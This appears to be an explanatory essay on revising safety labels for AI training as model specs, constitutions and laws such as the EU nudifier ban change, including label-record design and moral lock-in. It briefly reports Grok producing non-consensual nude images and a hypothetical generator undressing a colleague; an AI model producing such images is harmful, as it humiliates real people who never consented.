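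The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, take a written policy and a text to judge. They reason about how the policy applies, then give a verdict. A developer can change the rule by editing the policy. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and often launches a new model under strict policies that it adjusts as it learns more about the risks. In some recent launches, this kind of reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power.

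OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than the new models. The new models are also slow, so the company uses smaller classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner examines. If those classifiers were trained on old labels, they may never flag the cases that a new policy was meant to catch.

Models that read a written policy also retain past judgements. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' verdicts. A developer can delete the word "degrading" from a policy, but if the word stays, the model will probably apply it much as those experts did. Changing the policy also doesn't update the labels used for testing. When OpenAI tested the new models on a test set from 2022, it had to adapt one of its policies to allow for changes made since then, which is modest evidence of drift in only three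 years.

### What recent revisions altered

OpenAI has revised its Model Spec often. Its *Model Release Notes* list four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced another on 29 October 2026. OpenAI doesn't list the labels that each revision affects, but the labels in the last column would need rechecking.

| Revision | What changed | A label to check again |
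|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | "Safe completion", which offers what help is safe, replaced the older style of refusal | A bare refusal marked as the best reply |
| October 2025 | Guidance on self-harm now also covers delusions and mania, and a new section discourages emotional reliance on the assistant | Warm agreement with a user's delusion, marked as supportive |
| December 2025 | Added principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Violent roleplay marked as acceptable, if the user was 15 |
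| August 2026 | Clarified how to handle false premises | The flat-Earth reply, whichever way it was labelled |
| October 2026 | Reorganised the document around five values and dropped most style rules | A reply marked down only for its style |

The December revision shows why labels should be recorded with their context. A story can be acceptable for an adult but not for a teenager, so a developer who didn't record the user's age can't tell which labels to change.

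The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec lists its values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that the revision also moved a rule about controlling an agent's side effects from a level nobody can override to one users can override. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so most labels made under the old text are probably still valid.

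To decide which labels to change, a developer needs to know why a policy was edited, which a comparison of versions doesn't show. If OpenAI extended its self-harm guidance because it had learned that agreeing with delusions makes people worse off, then old labels for harm were mistaken. If it dropped a style rule because users prefer variety, only labels for breaking that rule are out of date.

Anthropic's January 2026 revision of its constitution replaced a list of principles with long explanations, which makes it harder to match old labels to the new text. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the document as a crucial part of training, and *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it to rank responses. The new document keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons, and labels based on those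 are easy to carry over. But a label that a grader gave under one sentence of the old list may have no matching sentence in the new document, so somebody has to judge whether the new reasons support it. Anthropic can't simply leave such labels alone, because it aims for all its other guidance and training to be consistent with the constitution (Anthropic, *Claude's Constitution*).

Training also takes time to catch up with new rules. OpenAI tries to keep the Model Spec no more than three months ahead of its models' behaviour. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the company admits that its models do not yet fully follow the October text. Until they do, a model can break the company's current rules by responding as it was trained to.

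### A new law and an old verdict

Suppose that in March 2026 a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks an image generator to undress her, and the generator produces the image. Five raters label it harmful because it humiliates a real person who never agreed to it.

Before the EU banned AI "nudifier" apps, non-consensual nudes produced by Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, had caused global outrage, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). EU negotiators agreed on the ban on 7 May. The regulation containing it entered into force on 27 July, as ComplexDiscovery reported in *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), but the ban did not apply until 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

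The raters' verdict doesn't change on 2 December, because the image was just as humiliating in March. New votes would cost money and almost certainly come out the same way. Michael McNamara, one of the ban's negotiators in the European Parliament, defended it on much the same ground as the raters. He argued in the Parliament's press release *AI Act* that these apps affect real people, overwhelmingly women, and exist to humiliate and degrade them.

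The new legal ground for the label is indirect. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban applies to companies that put an AI system on the EU market in order to make such content, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. It also applies to deployers, the organisations that use such systems. The ban therefore does not prohibit a single image, though the image may break a country's own laws. Training on the old label is now also one way for the developer to build the safety measures that the regulation requires.

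Rewriting the label as a list of features is harder. A grader can see that an image is sexual and shows a recognisable person, but not whether that person consented. A developer who leaves consent off the list will block images that the ban allows, such as one an adult model requested of herself. That may be sensible caution, since an assistant can't easily confirm who is asking, but the developer should record it as company policy, not law.

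### Whether training locks in today's mistakes

Laws against abuse can follow public outrage because people are free to become outraged. One worry about training on today's labels is that it could slow this process down. *ProgressGym* (2024), a set of tests for AI methods that try to keep up with moral change, starts from an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Today's moral judgements include mistakes that few people recognise yet.
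2. Assistants trained on those judgements repeat the mistakes to a great many people, who become less likely to change their minds.
3. Those people, and graders trained on the earlier labels, supply the next labels.

The mistakes therefore last longer than they would have otherwise, and may become permanent.

The first premise is hard to deny, because every earlier century had such mistakes. The second depends on how quickly people change their minds. Suppose 60% of people hold a mistaken view and 5% of them abandon it each year. After four years, they will be a minority. If an assistant that sides with the majority also wins over 3% of the dissenters each year, the majority lasts eight years. If it wins over 6%, the mistaken view settles at about 55% and remains the majority view. In this simple model, permanent lock-in requires the assistant to convert people at a higher rate than they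 would leave by themselves. A lower rate delays the change, which still harms whoever suffers from the mistake.

The third premise is strongest for graders. A pool of human raters changes as young people join it, some of whom will have grown up with different views, whereas a grader keeps applying the standards it was trained on until somebody retrains it.

*ProgressGym* uses nine centuries of text and 18 language models that represent different periods of history. It sets three tasks: following values as they change, predicting the next change, and managing the feedback between people's values and an AI system's. Its baseline methods either keep updating a model as values change or extrapolate from past trends.

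Forecasting moral opinion by extending a trend is risky. The share of Americans who told Gallup that gay and lesbian relations are morally acceptable rose by about 1.5 points a year between 2001 and 2022. At that rate it would have passed 72% in 2023, but it was 64%. Even a correct forecast wouldn't show that the change was an improvement. To learn moral progress from history, a researcher must first decide which past changes were progress, and that decision relies on today's judgements. A defender can reply that some cases, such as the abolition of slavery, are not seriously in dispute. A method might use these cases to model how people came to see a mistake, for example by hearing from those it hurt, without assuming what the next mistake will be.

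A simpler precaution is to keep dissenting raters' votes and reasons. If four raters approve of a reply and the fifth explains whom it wrongs, a later reader can find the objection.

### Whether easy editing moves norms without consent

Rubrics and features make locked-in norms easier to change, but they also give the developer more power. A few employees can edit a sentence in the rubric, have graders relabel the data overnight and train a model that gives millions of people different advice about, say, whether to cut off a difficult parent. Those people aren't consulted, and most won't notice the change.

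OpenAI replies that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". This argument has some merit. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) notes that OpenAI keeps a public changelog and version history for the Model Spec, and a record of this sort let Mowshowitz find the weakened rule on side effects. When raters' opinions drift and a developer retrains a reward model on them, outsiders have no written rule to compare with an earlier version.

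But people who are told about a change haven't necessarily agreed to it. Anyone at OpenAI can propose an edit, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The company has also asked the public which parts of the October revision they disagree with, but hasn't promised to act on the answers. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, it is also unclear whether outsiders who examine Anthropic's constitution will have any real authority to amend it.

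OpenAI acknowledges that the Model Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions, so a grader's instructions could change while the public document stays the same. Some rules can also change in effect without being edited. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October text has a new default on following relevant social norms, and what that default requires will change as the norms change.

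A developer could answer part of the objection by publishing the verdicts that an edit reverses. To find them, it would run the same grader on, say, 10,000 pairs under both the old rubric and the new one. If 2% of the labels changed, outsiders could read those 200 pairs and argue about them. This would also help with Mowshowitz's main complaint about the October text, that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't show what to do in difficult cases. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds little independent guidance on how to write these documents, which leaves room for such proposals. Publishing the reversed verdicts still wouldn't amount to consent, which matters more when an edit affects people who never use the assistant than when it changes how often the assistant uses bullet points.

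### What a record must keep

To revise a label, a developer needs at least its date, the version of the rubric behind it and the reasons for it. The record for the undressed colleague might look like this:

| Field | March 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Harmful | Harmful |
| Reasons | Sexual image of a real person who had not agreed to it | The same |
| Rubric | Version 4 | Version 5, which adds the EU ban |
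| Ground in the EU's AI Act | None | Article 5, on systems without reasonable safety measures |
| Who judged | Five raters, all agreeing | Carried over, not judged again |

The date keeps readers from assuming that the ban already applied in March. The rubric version lets the developer find every label made under rubric wording that has since changed. The words "carried over" show that the second entry repeats an earlier judgement. Without them, five votes could be counted as ten. The developer should keep the old entry when adding the new one, because anyone investigating a model trained in the spring needs to know what its labels were at the time.

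Recording the reasons for labels saves the most work when the facts change. If the labels on conversations about baby food had cited the advice of 2000, a developer could have searched for that citation in 2015 and reviewed a few hundred records. If the records had contained only the label "harmful", someone would have had to suspect a problem and then reread every conversation about feeding babies.
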